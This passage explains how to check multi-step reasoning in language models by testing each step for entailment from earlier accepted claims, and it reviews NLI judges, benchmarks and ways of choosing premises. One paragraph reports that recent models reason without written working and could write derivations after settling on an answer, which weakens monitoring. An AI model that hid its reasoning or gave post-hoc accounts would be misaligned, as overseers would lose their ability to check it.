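# Checking multi-step reasoning by entailment from previously accepted claims

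## What the check does and which errors it is meant to catch

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often write out intermediate steps before they give an answer, which researchers call chain-of-thought reasoning. This tends to improve answers to problems that take several steps, and it leaves a text that someone can inspect for mistakes. One way to inspect it is checking by entailment, in which a model reads the steps in order and judges each one using only the information in the question and the earlier steps that have already passed.

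A correct answer is weak evidence that the steps are correct. *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Ling, Fang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from a set of school maths problems. The task is to find how much more likely Jerry is to roll a number greater than 3 on a six-sided die than to roll two even numbers in a row. The chances are 50% and 25%, so the difference is 25 percentage points. GPT-3.5 wrongly put them at 1/3 and 1/12, then subtracted to get 1/4, the right answer. Such cases are common on hard problems. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, a survey by Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), cites a 2024 benchmark on which the rate of flawed reasoning with a correct answer reached 51.8% for olympiad-level mathematics.

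### Claims, entailment and soundness

A reasoning chain is a sequence of claims that leads from given information to a conclusion. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue et al., 2025) writes it as C₁, …, Cₙ, Cₙ₊₁, …, Cₙ₊ₘ. The first n are base claims (the question, the rules, the source text). The other m are derived claims, which the reasoner adds and the check must judge. The check assumes the base claims are true, so anyone who doubts them has to confirm them by other means.

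A claim may be a single equation or a whole theorem with its proof. Each claim gets one verdict, so a mistake within a long claim is not judged separately. Simple rules, such as starting a new step at every sentence or blank line, can divide a text into steps, but Lee and Hockenmaier point out that models format their reasoning differently, so the same rule can produce steps of very uneven size.

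Premises entail a claim when it follows from them. For example, "every train to Leeds stops at York" and "this train goes to Leeds" together entail that this train stops at York. A derived claim that fails the check lacks support in the given information, but it may still be true. In an example from You and colleagues, a short passage about Sarah putting on her running shoes neither entails that she lives in Philadelphia nor rules it out.

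A claim is sound here if it can be reached from the base claims by steps that each follow from earlier claims. In logic textbooks, an argument is sound if its conclusion follows from its premises, which makes it valid, and its premises are also true. The check does not require the base claims to be true, so errors in the source can carry over to the conclusion. For example, if a source text states that all whales are fish and that Moby is a whale, the check counts "Moby is a fish" as a sound claim, while a logician would call the argument valid but unsound.

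The strictest version of the idea applies to a chain as a whole. You and colleagues call a chain hard-sound if every derived claim gets the top score from an entailment model, a model that takes premises and one claim and returns a score from 0 to 1 on whether the claim follows. With E for the entailment model, the condition is

E((C₁, …, Cₙ₊ₖ₋₁), Cₙ₊ₖ) = 1 for every k from 1 to m.

A single bad step makes the condition fail, but the definition doesn't specify which of the other claims a reader can still rely on. To work that out, it helps to look at a chain with several mistakes.

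### Three errors in one chain

The DebugML project page for the work of You and colleagues uses a short algebra problem adapted from Lee and Hockenmaier's survey. The denominator of a fraction is 7 less than 3 times the numerator, and the fraction is equivalent to 2/5. What is the numerator?

| Step | Correct chain | Faulty chain | Error in the faulty chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Let the numerator be x | Let the numerator be x | none |
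| 2 | The denominator is 3x − 7 | The denominator is 3x − 7 | none |
| 3 | x / (3x − 7) = 2/5 | x / (3x − 7) = 3/5 | ungrounded |
| 4 | 5x = 6x − 14 | 5x = 9x − 20 | invalid |
| 5 | x = 14 | x = 5 | propagated |

The correct chain gives the fraction 14/35, which equals 2/5. The faulty chain goes wrong at step 3, where the model miscopies 2/5 as 3/5. This is an ungrounded error because the step misstates the given information. Step 4 is an invalid step, meaning that it does not follow from the claims it uses. Cross-multiplying x / (3x − 7) = 3/5 gives 5x = 9x − 21, but the chain has 9x − 20. Step 5 correctly solves 5x = 9x − 20 to get 4x = 20 and x = 5, but a numerator of 5 makes the fraction 5/8, not 2/5. This is a propagated error because the claim is wrong only as a result of the wrong equation it came from.

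An error can propagate even when the later algebra is correct. If step 4 had read 9x − 21, the chain would have ended at x = 21/4, and steps 4 and 5 would both have been correct deductions from the miscopied fraction. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) calls a propagated error an accumulation error and an error in the step itself a native error. Step 4 in the table rests on a wrong claim but also contains a slip of its own, which makes it a native error under the paper's definitions.

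Whether an error counts as ungrounded or invalid can depend on what the question contains. Lee and Hockenmaier give the example of the false statement that Albert Einstein died in 1965. If the question gives the year as 1955, the statement is ungrounded. If earlier steps supply only that Einstein was born in 1879 and died at 76, the statement is invalid because it is a failed inference.

Step 5 is the hard case for a judge that sees the whole chain. The claim x = 5 follows from the equation directly above it, 5x = 9x − 20, so a judge that compares the two lines will pass step 5, and it will be right about that single inference. To reject the claim, the judge has to find the mistake in step 4 and then ignore step 4 when judging step 5, even though step 4 is still in its input. You et al. observe that people reviewing an argument tend to disregard statements they have already found unsound,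 and that language models have trouble doing so.

### The rule, and its likeness to a proof

The checker starts by accepting all base claims. It then goes through the derived claims in order, using the entailment model to test whether each one follows from the claims accepted so far. If a claim follows, the checker accepts it and can use it as a premise when testing later claims; otherwise, the checker rejects it and leaves it out of later tests.

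In the faulty chain, steps 1 and 2 pass because they only name the numerator and restate the question's first sentence. Step 3 fails because the question gives 2/5. For step 4, the entailment model receives the question and steps 1 and 2 as premises. These entail 5x = 6x − 14, not 5x = 9x − 20, so step 4 fails. The premises for step 5 are the same and imply x = 14, so x = 5 fails too. The test catches all three errors but does not distinguish between them. To label step 5 as a propagated error, the checker must also compare it with the rejected claim it came from.

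A formal proof has the same structure. Every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines, and the base claims here serve as the axioms. Both rely on induction. If every claim accepted so far follows from the base claims, and the next claim follows from the accepted ones, then the next claim also follows from the base claims. The same argument applies to each later claim, including the conclusion, but only if the judge is right at every step. A proof checker compares each line with a fixed list of inference rules, whereas an entailment model has no such list and can misjudge any inference.

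The check also differs from a formal proof in how it treats steps after a mistake. One bad line invalidates a formal proof, and Mukherjee and colleagues note that earlier work on reasoning chains similarly discarded every step after the first error. That is stricter than necessary. If the faulty chain had a sixth step with the claim that 2/5 equals 0.4, that step would depend only on the question and would pass.

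For a chain without mistakes, the accepted claims and the earlier claims are the same set, so the rule agrees with hard soundness. The two differ only after the first failure. This difference helps people who need a verdict on each claim, for example to use an intermediate result or to repair the chain from the point where it failed. The rule's treatment of step 5 adds little for someone who wants a single verdict on the whole chain, because the chain already failed at step 3.

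The rule can also reject a true claim. In the die problem, both intermediate probabilities fail the check, so the final figure of 25% has to follow from the question alone. It does, but only through a calculation that the accepted claims no longer contain. Whether it passes depends on how many missing steps the entailment model can bridge and still recognise the inference as valid.

### The usual alternatives

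Most checking of reasoning chains works in other ways. One is the whole-chain judge, a language model that reads the entire chain and marks every step in one pass. It needs little compute and no special training. Ling and colleagues ran an early test of a simpler task, deciding whether a chain contained any mistake at all. They sampled 50 valid and 50 flawed chains from each of six datasets and gave them to GPT-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. On grade-school maths problems, with no worked examples in the prompt, it judged about 98% of the valid chains correctly but only 4% of the flawed ones, because it answered "correct" to nearly everything. Its overall accuracy on most of the datasets was about 50%, no better than chance. That model is long out of date, and these figures should not be applied to current ones. The explanation Ling and colleagues offered has lasted longer.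 They conjectured that most of what comes before any given step is irrelevant to it and misleads the judge.

A process reward model is trained to score each step of a solution, given the steps before it. It is usually a language model with a small scoring layer on top. Lee and Hockenmaier distinguish training datasets that mark each step as correct or incorrect from those that estimate how likely a solution is to reach the right answer from that step onward. A model trained on such estimates mostly measures whether a step is likely to lead to the right answer, so it may give a high score to a step that does not follow from the earlier ones. With either kind of data, the model's input still includes the earlier steps that are wrong, so step 5 of the fraction problem poses the same difficulty for it as for a whole-chain judge. DebugML reports that existing datasets for error detection often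 label only the first error in a chain, which limits how much they can help.

Checking from restricted premises developed alongside these methods. In 2023, Ling and colleagues had models cite the premises of each step as they wrote it, then checked it against only those premises. In February 2025, Mukherjee and colleagues added premise links to chains that models had written in the ordinary way. ARES (Autoregressive Reasoning Entailment Stability), introduced by You and colleagues in July 2025, accepts uncertain claims with a probability instead of a yes or no. *VeryTrace* (2026) translates reasoning into typed steps, such as computations and deductions, that refer to their premises.

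### What lies outside the check

A chain of reasoning can be poor even if every claim in it is sound. Lee and Hockenmaier sort the criteria for judging steps into four groups: groundedness, validity, coherence and utility. Checking by entailment addresses the first two. Coherence is whether earlier steps have prepared the reader for the current one. If a writer leaves a step out of a correct chain, the next step may be puzzling even though it still follows from what came before. Utility is whether a step helps to reach the answer. In a puzzle that asks for 24 from four given numbers, "5 + 7 = 12" is true whether or not it is part of a solution, so an entailment check should not reject it.

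The check also covers only the written text, not the computation inside the model that produced the answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) treats the validity of a written chain and its faithfulness as separate targets for evaluation. A chain is faithful if it accurately represents how the model arrived at its answer. (Some authors use "faithful" for text that agrees with the question and the earlier steps, which is close to what "sound" means here.) According to the paper, the written steps still deserve to be taken seriously because a single pass through a model of the usual design allows only a fixed depth of computation, and writing out intermediate results is a way past that limit.

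Recent models can do a good deal of reasoning without writing it down. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems in the institute's tests with no written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, whereas earlier models had reached about 6 minutes. A model with that ability could settle on an answer first and write a derivation afterwards. If each step follows, the derivation still supports its conclusion, much as a published proof holds however the mathematician found it. But a passing score doesn't show why the model gave that answer, or whether it would reason the same way about the next problem.

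## The entailment model: how one step is judged

The entailment model judges each derived claim. Most work on such models builds on natural language inference (NLI), a task in which a system reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). In a reasoning chain, the accepted claims are the premise and the claim being tested is the hypothesis.

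### What counts as following

Much NLI data records the judgments of ordinary readers. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, showed crowd workers photo captions without the photos. For each caption, the workers wrote one sentence that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. The instructions included these examples for the caption "Two dogs are running through a field":

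| Label | Hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Entailment | There are animals outdoors |
| Neutral | Some puppies are running to catch a stick |
| Contradiction | The pets are sitting on a couch |

The resulting dataset, SNLI, has 570,152 sentence pairs. The workers could use what they knew about the world as well as the caption. Even the first example needs some of that knowledge, since a formal proof that there are animals outdoors would need two more premises, that dogs are animals and that fields are outdoors.

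This standard is looser than deduction. The guidelines for NIST's *7th Textual Entailment Challenge @ TAC 2011* (2011), a contest from the US standards agency, give the usual definition: a text entails a hypothesis H if a typical reader "would infer that H is most likely true". The definition assumes common background knowledge, and "most likely" allows exceptions. In the example from You and colleagues, Sarah puts on her running shoes and stretches by the sidewalk as the sun sets. Most readers would conclude that she is going for an evening run, although this doesn't follow deductively, since she might be on her way to a gym. You and colleagues suggest that an entailment model might score the claim at 0.85.

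The looser standard makes a chain of steps less like a proof. In deduction, if A entails B and B entails C, then A entails C. That can fail when "entails" means "makes most likely", because small doubts add up. If each of five steps has a 90% chance of being right given the steps before it, the chance that all five are right is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The two standards rarely differ for algebra, since a line either follows or doesn't. But a strict judge would reject nearly every step in a news story or a medical summary, because most rely on unstated facts.

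### Unsupported claims and false claims

A claim fails the check if its label is neutral or contradiction, but only contradiction means that the claim is false if the premises are true.

*A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) presents REVEAL, a benchmark that compares factual statements in model-written answers with passages from Wikipedia. The passages neither supported nor contradicted 38.6% of the statements. The researchers examined 40 of these by hand and found that 19 were false and 21 were true. For 13 of the true statements, the passage was relevant, but confirming the statement took further knowledge, such as which football teams play in Spain's La Liga.

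Whether two sentences are labeled contradictory or neutral can also depend on whether the reader takes them to describe the same event. Bowman and colleagues give the example of one sentence that reports a boat sinking in the Pacific and another that reports a boat sinking in the Atlantic. These contradict each other only if they are about the same boat sinking. Photo captions reduced this problem because both sentences had to describe the same scene. Reasoning chains about a single problem mostly avoid it too, but it returns if a chain uses x for two different quantities.

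A judge can also confuse whether a claim is true with whether it follows from the premises. *Entailer* (2022), a question-answering system, scores these separately, with a "direct" score for whether a statement is true and an entailment score for whether a set of premises supports it. "Paris is in France" should get a high direct score but a low entailment score if the only premise is that Leeds is in England. The check described here needs only the entailment score.

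### Trained classifiers and prompted models

The judge can be a classifier, usually a fairly small language model fine-tuned on labelled NLI pairs. It takes the premise and hypothesis together as input and returns a probability for each of the three labels. The entailment probability can serve directly as the score. These models need little compute and their output always has the same format, but which pairs they label as entailment depends on their training data.

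The other kind is a general language model with instructions in a prompt. It is more flexible because a user can change the standard by rewriting the prompt, but the wording has to make the standard clear. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), for example, prompts the model to judge whether the current step is "logically correct". That phrase could mean that the step is true, that it follows from the line above, or that it follows from the question. You et al. adjusted their prompts by hand for each dataset. Simple, natural wording worked best on DeltaBench, a collection of long reasoning chains, while the other datasets needed more explicit descriptions of what counts as entailed.

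ARES, the method of You and colleagues, can ask the model for one of seven labels, which it converts to scores:

| Label | Score |
|---|---|
| Very Likely | 1.0 |
| Likely | 0.8 |
| Somewhat Likely | 0.6 |
| Neutral | 0.5 |
| Somewhat Unlikely | 0.4 |
| Unlikely | 0.2 |
| Very Unlikely | 0.0 |

A simpler alternative is a yes/no question, scored 1 or 0, but this treats Sarah's probable run as either a certainty or an error. The seven-point scale can record that the run is only probable, although its numbers are a convention. A score of 0.8 means that the model chose "Likely", and whether 80% of such claims are correct depends on the model's calibration.

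A trained classifier that labels a claim neutral gives it a low entailment probability, but on the seven-point scale "Neutral" is worth 0.5. An unsupported claim such as "Sarah lives in Philadelphia" could therefore score halfway between a claim that follows from the premises and one that they rule out. Whether it passes then depends on where the user sets the cut-off.

A third option is to read the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answer words. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, scored several models this way and found that some strongly favoured one answer. On a dataset with three labels of roughly equal frequency, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the same label for 52% of the items. Subtracting each answer's average score across the dataset removes a constant preference like this and doesn't require the correct labels.

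### Steps that need several premises

Most early NLI datasets pair one premise sentence with one hypothesis, but a reasoning step often combines several claims. Lai and colleagues introduced entailment from multiple premises in 2017. *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) linked such steps into trees. Its dataset, EntailmentBank, has 1,840 trees for school science questions, with 5,881 steps in total. Each tree starts from known facts, combines them into intermediate conclusions and ends at the answer. In one step, the facts that reflective objects reflect light and that a mirror is a reflective object together entail that a mirror reflects light.

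A typical step in EntailmentBank combines two facts into one conclusion. The annotators aimed to include all the knowledge a young child would need, and each question took them about 20 minutes. Even so, they used the reader's standard, requiring a conclusion that "a person would typically infer". EntailmentBank's trees have the same structure as the check, because each intermediate conclusion becomes a premise for the next step.

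Two methods for scoring reasoning chains, ROSCOE and ReCEval, rely largely on comparing sentences in pairs. Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ROSCOE*, use a trained NLI classifier to estimate the probability p that two sentences contradict each other. With hᵢ for the i-th step, the score for consistency within a chain is

1 − max p(hᵢ, hⱼ), taken over all pairs of steps with j < i.

A second score compares each step with each sentence of the source text in the same way. Each score depends only on the highest contradiction probability, so one contradictory pair is enough to give the whole chain a bad score. For a chain of ten steps and a source of ten sentences, the method makes 45 comparisons between steps and 100 between steps and source sentences.

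*ReCEval* (Prasad, Saha and colleagues, 2023) first splits each step into its premises and its conclusion. Its inter-step score is again one minus the highest contradiction probability, this time between the conclusion and any single source sentence or earlier conclusion. Its intra-step score joins the premises stated in the step and measures whether together they entail the conclusion. A neutral conclusion gets a low intra-step score, so this score can catch unsupported claims as well as contradictions. However, it can only use premises that the step restates, and a line such as "Therefore, 5x = 6x − 14" restates none.

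Since people often leave a premise out, Prasad and colleagues offer a more lenient version of the intra-step score. It measures how much the stated premises P help a language model produce the conclusion c:

log g(c given P) − log g′(c given nothing),

where g and g′ are the probabilities from two trained models. A positive value means that the premises make the conclusion easier to produce. That tolerates gaps, but a wrong conclusion that sounds natural after the premises could also score well.

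A small example shows what pairwise comparison misses. Suppose the accepted claims are:

- A: Every parcel posted on Monday arrived by Thursday.
- B: Ana posted her parcel on Monday.

A reasoner might then add the correct claim that Ana's parcel arrived by Thursday, or the false claim that it arrived on Friday.

| Premises | "Ana's parcel arrived by Thursday" | "Ana's parcel arrived on Friday" |
|---|---|---|
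| A only | neutral | neutral |
| B only | neutral | neutral |
| A and B | entailment | contradiction |

In the first two rows, neither A nor B alone contradicts or entails the claim. A pairwise check for contradictions therefore accepts both claims, while a pairwise check for entailment rejects both. Only a judge that reads A and B together can tell the claims apart. DebugML makes the same objection to ROSCOE and ReCEval and adds that the earlier claim in a pair may itself be wrong.

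Pairwise comparison has the advantage of short inputs, which resemble the sentence pairs used to train NLI classifiers. A judge given many premises at once has a harder task and may overlook the two that the step depends on.

### How often judges are right about real steps

REVEAL was an early test of entailment models on reasoning written by language models. It covers 3,360 steps in 1,002 answers, and five people usually labelled each step. The labellers separated factual steps, which need support from an outside source, from logical steps, which have to follow from the question and earlier steps. Jacovi and colleagues tested an 11-billion-parameter classifier trained for NLI, along with several prompted models.

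The results below are macro-F1 scores out of 100. The F1 score for incorrect steps combines the share of the judge's "incorrect" verdicts that are right with the share of incorrect steps that it finds. The F1 score for correct steps is computed the same way, and macro-F1 is the average of the two.

| Judge | Factual steps | Logical steps |
|---|---|---|
| T5 classifier with NLI training | 88.4 | 47.3 |
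| PaLM-2-L, prompted | 85.9 | 77.6 |
| Flan-PaLM-540B, prompted | 85.1 | 68.6 |
| GPT-3, prompted | 81.4 | 59.4 |
| Flan-UL2-20B, prompted | 65.2 | 59.4 |

The classifier scored highest on judging whether a passage supports a fact but lowest on judging logical steps. More than 80% of the logical steps were correct, so always answering "correct" would have scored about 45, close to the classifier's 47.3. Jacovi and colleagues concluded that training on simple factual claims doesn't carry over to complex logical structures. The classifier was biased towards answering "incorrect", while the prompted models were biased towards "correct". The prompted models' F1 was above 85 for correct logical steps but only about 33 to 47 for incorrect ones.

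Judging steps separately still helped. PaLM-2-L scored 61.9 when it judged the correctness of a whole answer in one go, and 76.4 when its judgments of single steps were combined. GPT-3 improved from 35.6 to 71.9. However, REVEAL leaves the correctness of a logical step undefined if it comes after an incorrect one, so these results don't cover errors carried over from earlier steps.

Newer models do better, but they still make enough mistakes to matter in long chains. Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C2-Faith*, took 450 maths solutions in which human labellers had approved every step. They replaced one step in the middle of each solution with a plausible but illogical version, then gave a judge that step and the ones before it. Because all the earlier steps were correct, the judge had the same kind of premises that the check would supply. In a second run, they kept the original step to measure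 false alarms.

| Judge | Faulty steps caught | Correct steps wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 caught the most errors partly because it flagged so many steps. Even o4-mini's false-alarm rate of 10.4% is a problem for checking step by step. If false alarms were independent, a judge with that rate would wrongly flag at least one step in about 76% of correct solutions of the median length, 13 steps. When o4-mini read whole correct solutions in one pass, it flagged 40.4% of them. A false alarm also does more damage in the step-by-step check, because the rejected claim can't be used as a premise for later ones.

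Some of the false alarms may reflect a stricter standard rather than a mistake. The human labellers marked steps as correct and useful, but such steps don't always follow from the previous ones without a gap. The faulty steps were artificial, often made by changing a number or operator, and natural errors may be harder to spot. All three judges date from 2025, so the best current models probably perform better.

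Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LogicGraph*, compared judges with human experts on proofs for logic problems that have 2 to 19 valid solutions. Even with reference solutions to consult, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp agreed with the experts on 77% of steps, its reasoning version on 87% and Gemini 3 Pro on 86%. Agreement on whole proofs was lower, at 71% to 84%. A pipeline with a logic solver agreed with the experts on 98.8% of steps, so their verdicts were consistent enough for a judge to match almost completely.

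### Shortcuts that bypass the premises

A judge can also reach the right verdict without doing the inference. In 2018, Gururangan and colleagues and Poliak and colleagues found that classifiers could often guess an NLI label from the hypothesis alone. Crowd workers who had to write a false sentence often used words such as "not", "no" or "never", so a classifier could learn that negation signals contradiction. The problem also affects MNLI, a successor to SNLI. *Lost in Inference* (2024) explains that MNLI draws its premises from nine sources of written and spoken English, but that its collection procedure was similar to SNLI's. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis trained a simple word-counting classifier on MNLI hypotheses alone and got 54.3% accuracy, compared with about 33% for guessing.

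*Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) measured the same bias in RoBERTa, a trained NLI model, by giving it uninformative premises. The model's accuracy was 23.3 percentage points higher on hypotheses with known cues than on hypotheses without them, where it did worse than random guessing.

Word overlap is another shortcut. McCoy and colleagues found in 2019 that NLI models relied heavily on whether the premise and hypothesis shared words. A model that does this may decide that "the teacher thanked the nurse" entails "the nurse thanked the teacher". This error is especially likely with reasoning chains because they repeat so much of the question. For example, the miscopied equation in the fraction problem, x / (3x − 7) = 3/5, differs from the correct one by a single digit.

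Prompted models still benefit from cues in the hypothesis, though they don't depend on them. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested eight language models in November 2026 on new sentence pairs, with premises from Wikipedia text too recent for any of the models to have seen. Some hypotheses followed MNLI's style, while others avoided its best-known cues. The researchers then deleted all the nouns, which removes much of the meaning but leaves words like "not" in place. They measured the share of above-chance performance that each model kept:

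| What remained of the text | MNLI-style pairs | Pairs without the cues |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except nouns | 50–75% | 37–57% |
| Only nouns and verbs | 42–59% | 62–74% |

All eight models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style pairs when the nouns were removed. The advantage reversed in all seven models given the second test, which removed the cue words. But on intact pairs without the cues, the eight models were right 93% to 98% of the time, so they can draw these inferences without the shortcut. The new pairs were fairly easy, and a single volunteer had checked most of them. The experiment did not test word overlap, which Talman and Chatzikyriakidis mention as a cue that some of the models may still use.

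Larger models can also judge a claim from background knowledge instead of the premises. The same researchers took 1,519 yes/no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical benchmark, and removed the evidence passages. The models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance, most likely because they already knew the answers. In an entailment check, a judge with such knowledge may pass a claim that is true but doesn't follow from the accepted claims. A simple way to look for this is to run the judge again without the premises. If the score barely changes, the premises probably had little effect on it.

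## Choosing the premises for each step

For each claim, the checker has to decide which earlier claims to show the entailment model. Under the basic rule, it shows every accepted claim. *BiVerify* (2026), a system for checking maths solutions, similarly lists a solution's main claims in order and judges each one from the question and the claims it has already verified. A checker could also show all earlier claims, including those that failed, or only the base claims, or only the few claims that the step uses.

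The table compares these choices on the last step of the fraction problem, assuming the judge assesses each line of algebra correctly. The faulty chain ends by solving 5x = 9x − 20 to get x = 5, and the correct chain ends with x = 14.

| Premises shown to the judge | x = 5 (faulty chain) | x = 14 (correct chain) |
|---|---|---|
| All earlier claims | passes | passes |
| Accepted claims | fails | passes |
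| Base claims only | fails | may fail |
| Claims the step uses | passes | passes |

A judge that sees all earlier claims accepts x = 5 because the wrong equation is among its premises. That equation also contradicts the question. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so a strict judge would have to accept every later claim.

Showing the judge only the base claims keeps out every earlier mistake. But the judge then has to redo the whole derivation up to that step, and it may not recognise that a claim ten steps from the question is correct. Some steps also make no sense alone, such as "subtract the second equation from the first". You et al. tested this choice as a baseline called Entail-Base, along with Entail-Prev, which shows the judge all earlier claims.

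A judge that receives only the claims a step uses has a short input and one inference to assess. A step that follows from a wrong premise still passes, so the checker needs another way to catch propagated errors. The judge can also miss a conflict with a claim that the step doesn't use. For example, if step 2 gives Ana's age as 12 and step 9 derives 14 from other claims, a judge given only the premises of step 9 can't detect the contradiction. The checker also has to identify which claims each step uses.

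### Citations written by the reasoner

The simplest way to find out which premises a step uses is to have the reasoner cite them. Ling and colleagues designed a format called Natural Program, in which a model first writes the facts in the question as a numbered list. Each reasoning step then starts with its own number and the numbers of the lines it uses, for example "#6 (by #2 #5)". The model should cite the smallest set of lines that supports the step. The researchers taught GPT-3.5-turbo the format with one worked example, or two for questions about dates.

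To check a step, the program copies the cited lines and the step into a new prompt, with an instruction to double-check the reasoning and end with "yes" or "no". The model may use common knowledge in this check. If Marin eats 4 apples a day and the question is how many he eats in November, a step can rely on November having 30 days without citing it.

The check can reject a step even when its arithmetic is right. In one problem, 0.81 inches of rain fell in March and 0.35 inches less fell in April. GPT-3.5-turbo correctly calculated 0.46 inches for April, but it cited only the fact about April, which doesn't include the 0.81 figure. Ling and colleagues count this as a real error because the cited premise doesn't support the step, but it is a false alarm for someone who only wants to know whether the answer is right.

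Because a model's verdict can vary from run to run, the method uses voting. It samples ten chains for each question, asks the model for three verdicts on each step and takes the majority verdict. It then discards any chain with a failed step and returns the most common answer among the rest. If no chains remain, it can answer "unknown". More votes did little to catch errors, however. On AddSub, a set of simple arithmetic problems, raising the number of votes from one to ten increased accuracy on valid chains from 86% to 92%, but on flawed chains only from 38% to 40%. Voting reduces the effect of random errors, but it doesn't help when the model makes the same mistake every time.

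Ling and colleagues tested the judge on the six datasets from their whole-chain test. The table gives its percentage accuracy; guessing would score 50%. GSM8K contains grade-school maths problems, AQuA contains multiple-choice algebra problems, and MATH contains competition problems.

| Dataset | Whole chain in one pass | Each step, all earlier lines | Each step, cited lines only |
|---|---|---|---|
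| GSM8K | 50 | 60 | 84 |
| AQuA | 50 | 61 | 67 |
| MATH | 50 | 57 | 73 |
| AddSub | 49 | 60 | 68 |
| Date understanding | 63 | 51 | 73 |
| Last Letters | 51 | 51 | 51 |
| Overall | 52 | 57 | 69 |

With cited lines only, the judge caught 54% of the flawed chains, compared with 7% when it read whole chains, but its accuracy on valid chains fell from 97% to 85%. The worked example in the judge's prompt mattered at least as much as the choice of premises. Without it, accuracy with cited lines was only 53%. The scores are out of date, but comparing them across conditions is still useful because the same model did all the judging.

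Results didn't improve on Last Letters, where the task is to join the last letters of a list of words. The judge approved 96% of the valid chains but caught only 6% of the flawed ones. Ling and colleagues suggest that each step in this task depends on all the previous ones, so there is little to leave out. Removing the worked example from the prompt reversed the judge's bias, and it then approved 12% of valid chains and caught 80% of flawed ones.

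Filtering out chains that failed the check slightly lowered the accuracy of the final answers, partly because some of the rejected chains had the right answer. The check could also miss misreadings of the question. It missed one in a problem that asks how many pennies Melanie has after her parents add to a bank that held 10 quarters and 17 pennies. GPT-3.5-turbo converted the quarters into 250 pennies, treating "pennies" as an amount of money when the question was about coins.

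### Premises added to a finished chain

Most reasoning chains don't cite their premises. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore add the citations afterwards, which turns an ordinary chain into what they call a Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chain, or PARC. They define the premises P of a step s by two conditions. Here F is 1 if the given claims are enough to settle whether the step is correct, and 0 otherwise:

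- Verifiability: F(s given P) = 1.
- Minimality: F(s given P without p) = 0 for every p in P.

Under this definition, a wrong step also has premises. In the faulty chain, x / (3x − 7) = 3/5 is the premise of 5x = 9x − 20, because it is enough to show that the second equation should end in 21. A step can have more than one minimal set of premises. If a chain derives x = 14 in two ways, either result is enough for a later step that uses x.

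Mukherjee and colleagues tried two ways of finding the premises. In the first, they query the model once per step, giving it the question, the chain so far and the next step, and the model lists every earlier step that the next one directly relies on. In the second, they query the model about each pair of steps separately. A ten-step chain takes ten queries with the first method and involves 45 pairs with the second.

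Precision is the share of the model's links that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct links that the model found. If a step depends on the question and step 2, and the model lists the question, step 1 and step 2, then precision is 67% because two of its three links are correct, and recall is 100% because it found both correct links. The table gives results for one query per step, in per cent.

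| Model | GSM8K precision | GSM8K recall | MATH precision | MATH recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 67.4 | 63.5 | 55.9 | 59.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.6 | 89.3 | 51.0 | 82.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 81.3 | 97.6 | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.9 | 94.4 | 69.4 | 89.8 |

Asking about pairs took more compute and usually worked worse. For GPT-4o on correct GSM8K solutions, asking about pairs raised recall from 93.7% to 99.0% but cut precision from 89.4% to 75.3%. On incorrect solutions, both measures fell. The model often linked a step to claims that the step relied on only indirectly, such as a premise of its premise.

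Mukherjee and colleagues treat recall as the more important measure. If a premise is missing, the judge lacks some of the support for the step and may reject a correct claim, and the mistake affects every later step that uses the claim. Small gaps in recall also add up. If a model finds each premise with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, it finds all the premises of a three-premise step only 73% of the time.

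An extra premise usually only lengthens the input, although irrelevant text can also shift a judge's verdict. It does more harm when the checker uses the links between steps and their premises to trace errors, because an extra link to a wrong step makes a correct step look like a propagated error. On MATH, about three in ten of the links found by even the larger models were wrong.

### Finding propagated errors with the graph

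After identifying the premises, PARC checks each step with two prompts. In the first, the judge sees only the step and checks it for calculation errors. In the second, the judge also sees the question and the premises, and is instructed to assume the premises are correct and check whether the step follows from them. A program then goes through the dependency graph and marks a step as a propagated error if it passed both checks but has at least one incorrect premise.

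In the fraction problem, the judge should reject steps 3 and 4 but pass step 5. The program then marks step 5 as a propagated error because it depends on step 4. The basic rule doesn't provide this label, which lets a person repairing the chain see that the algebra in step 5 is fine and the mistake is in an earlier step.

To test the method, Mukherjee and colleagues built a dataset called PERL. They sampled 1,000 problems from each of four maths collections and had Llama 3.1 8B solve them. From each collection they drew about 50 solutions with the right final answer and 50 with a wrong one. GPT-4o then put mistakes into some of the correct solutions and changed the later steps to match. PERL contains 607 solutions, with 2,134 correct steps, 764 native errors and 741 propagated errors.

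OpenAI's o1-preview labelled the premises and errors. Two of the researchers checked 71 samples and found problems with 4 of the premise labels and 5 of the error labels. The labels are therefore mostly reliable, but small differences between methods are weak evidence that one is better.

The baseline judge saw the question and all earlier steps and, in a single prompt, chose between "correct" and the error types. The table shows percentage accuracy on GSM8K solutions with wrong answers. In the PARC columns, each model found the premises itself.

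| Type of step | Llama 3.1 70B, all steps | Llama 3.1 70B, PARC | GPT-4o, all steps | GPT-4o, PARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
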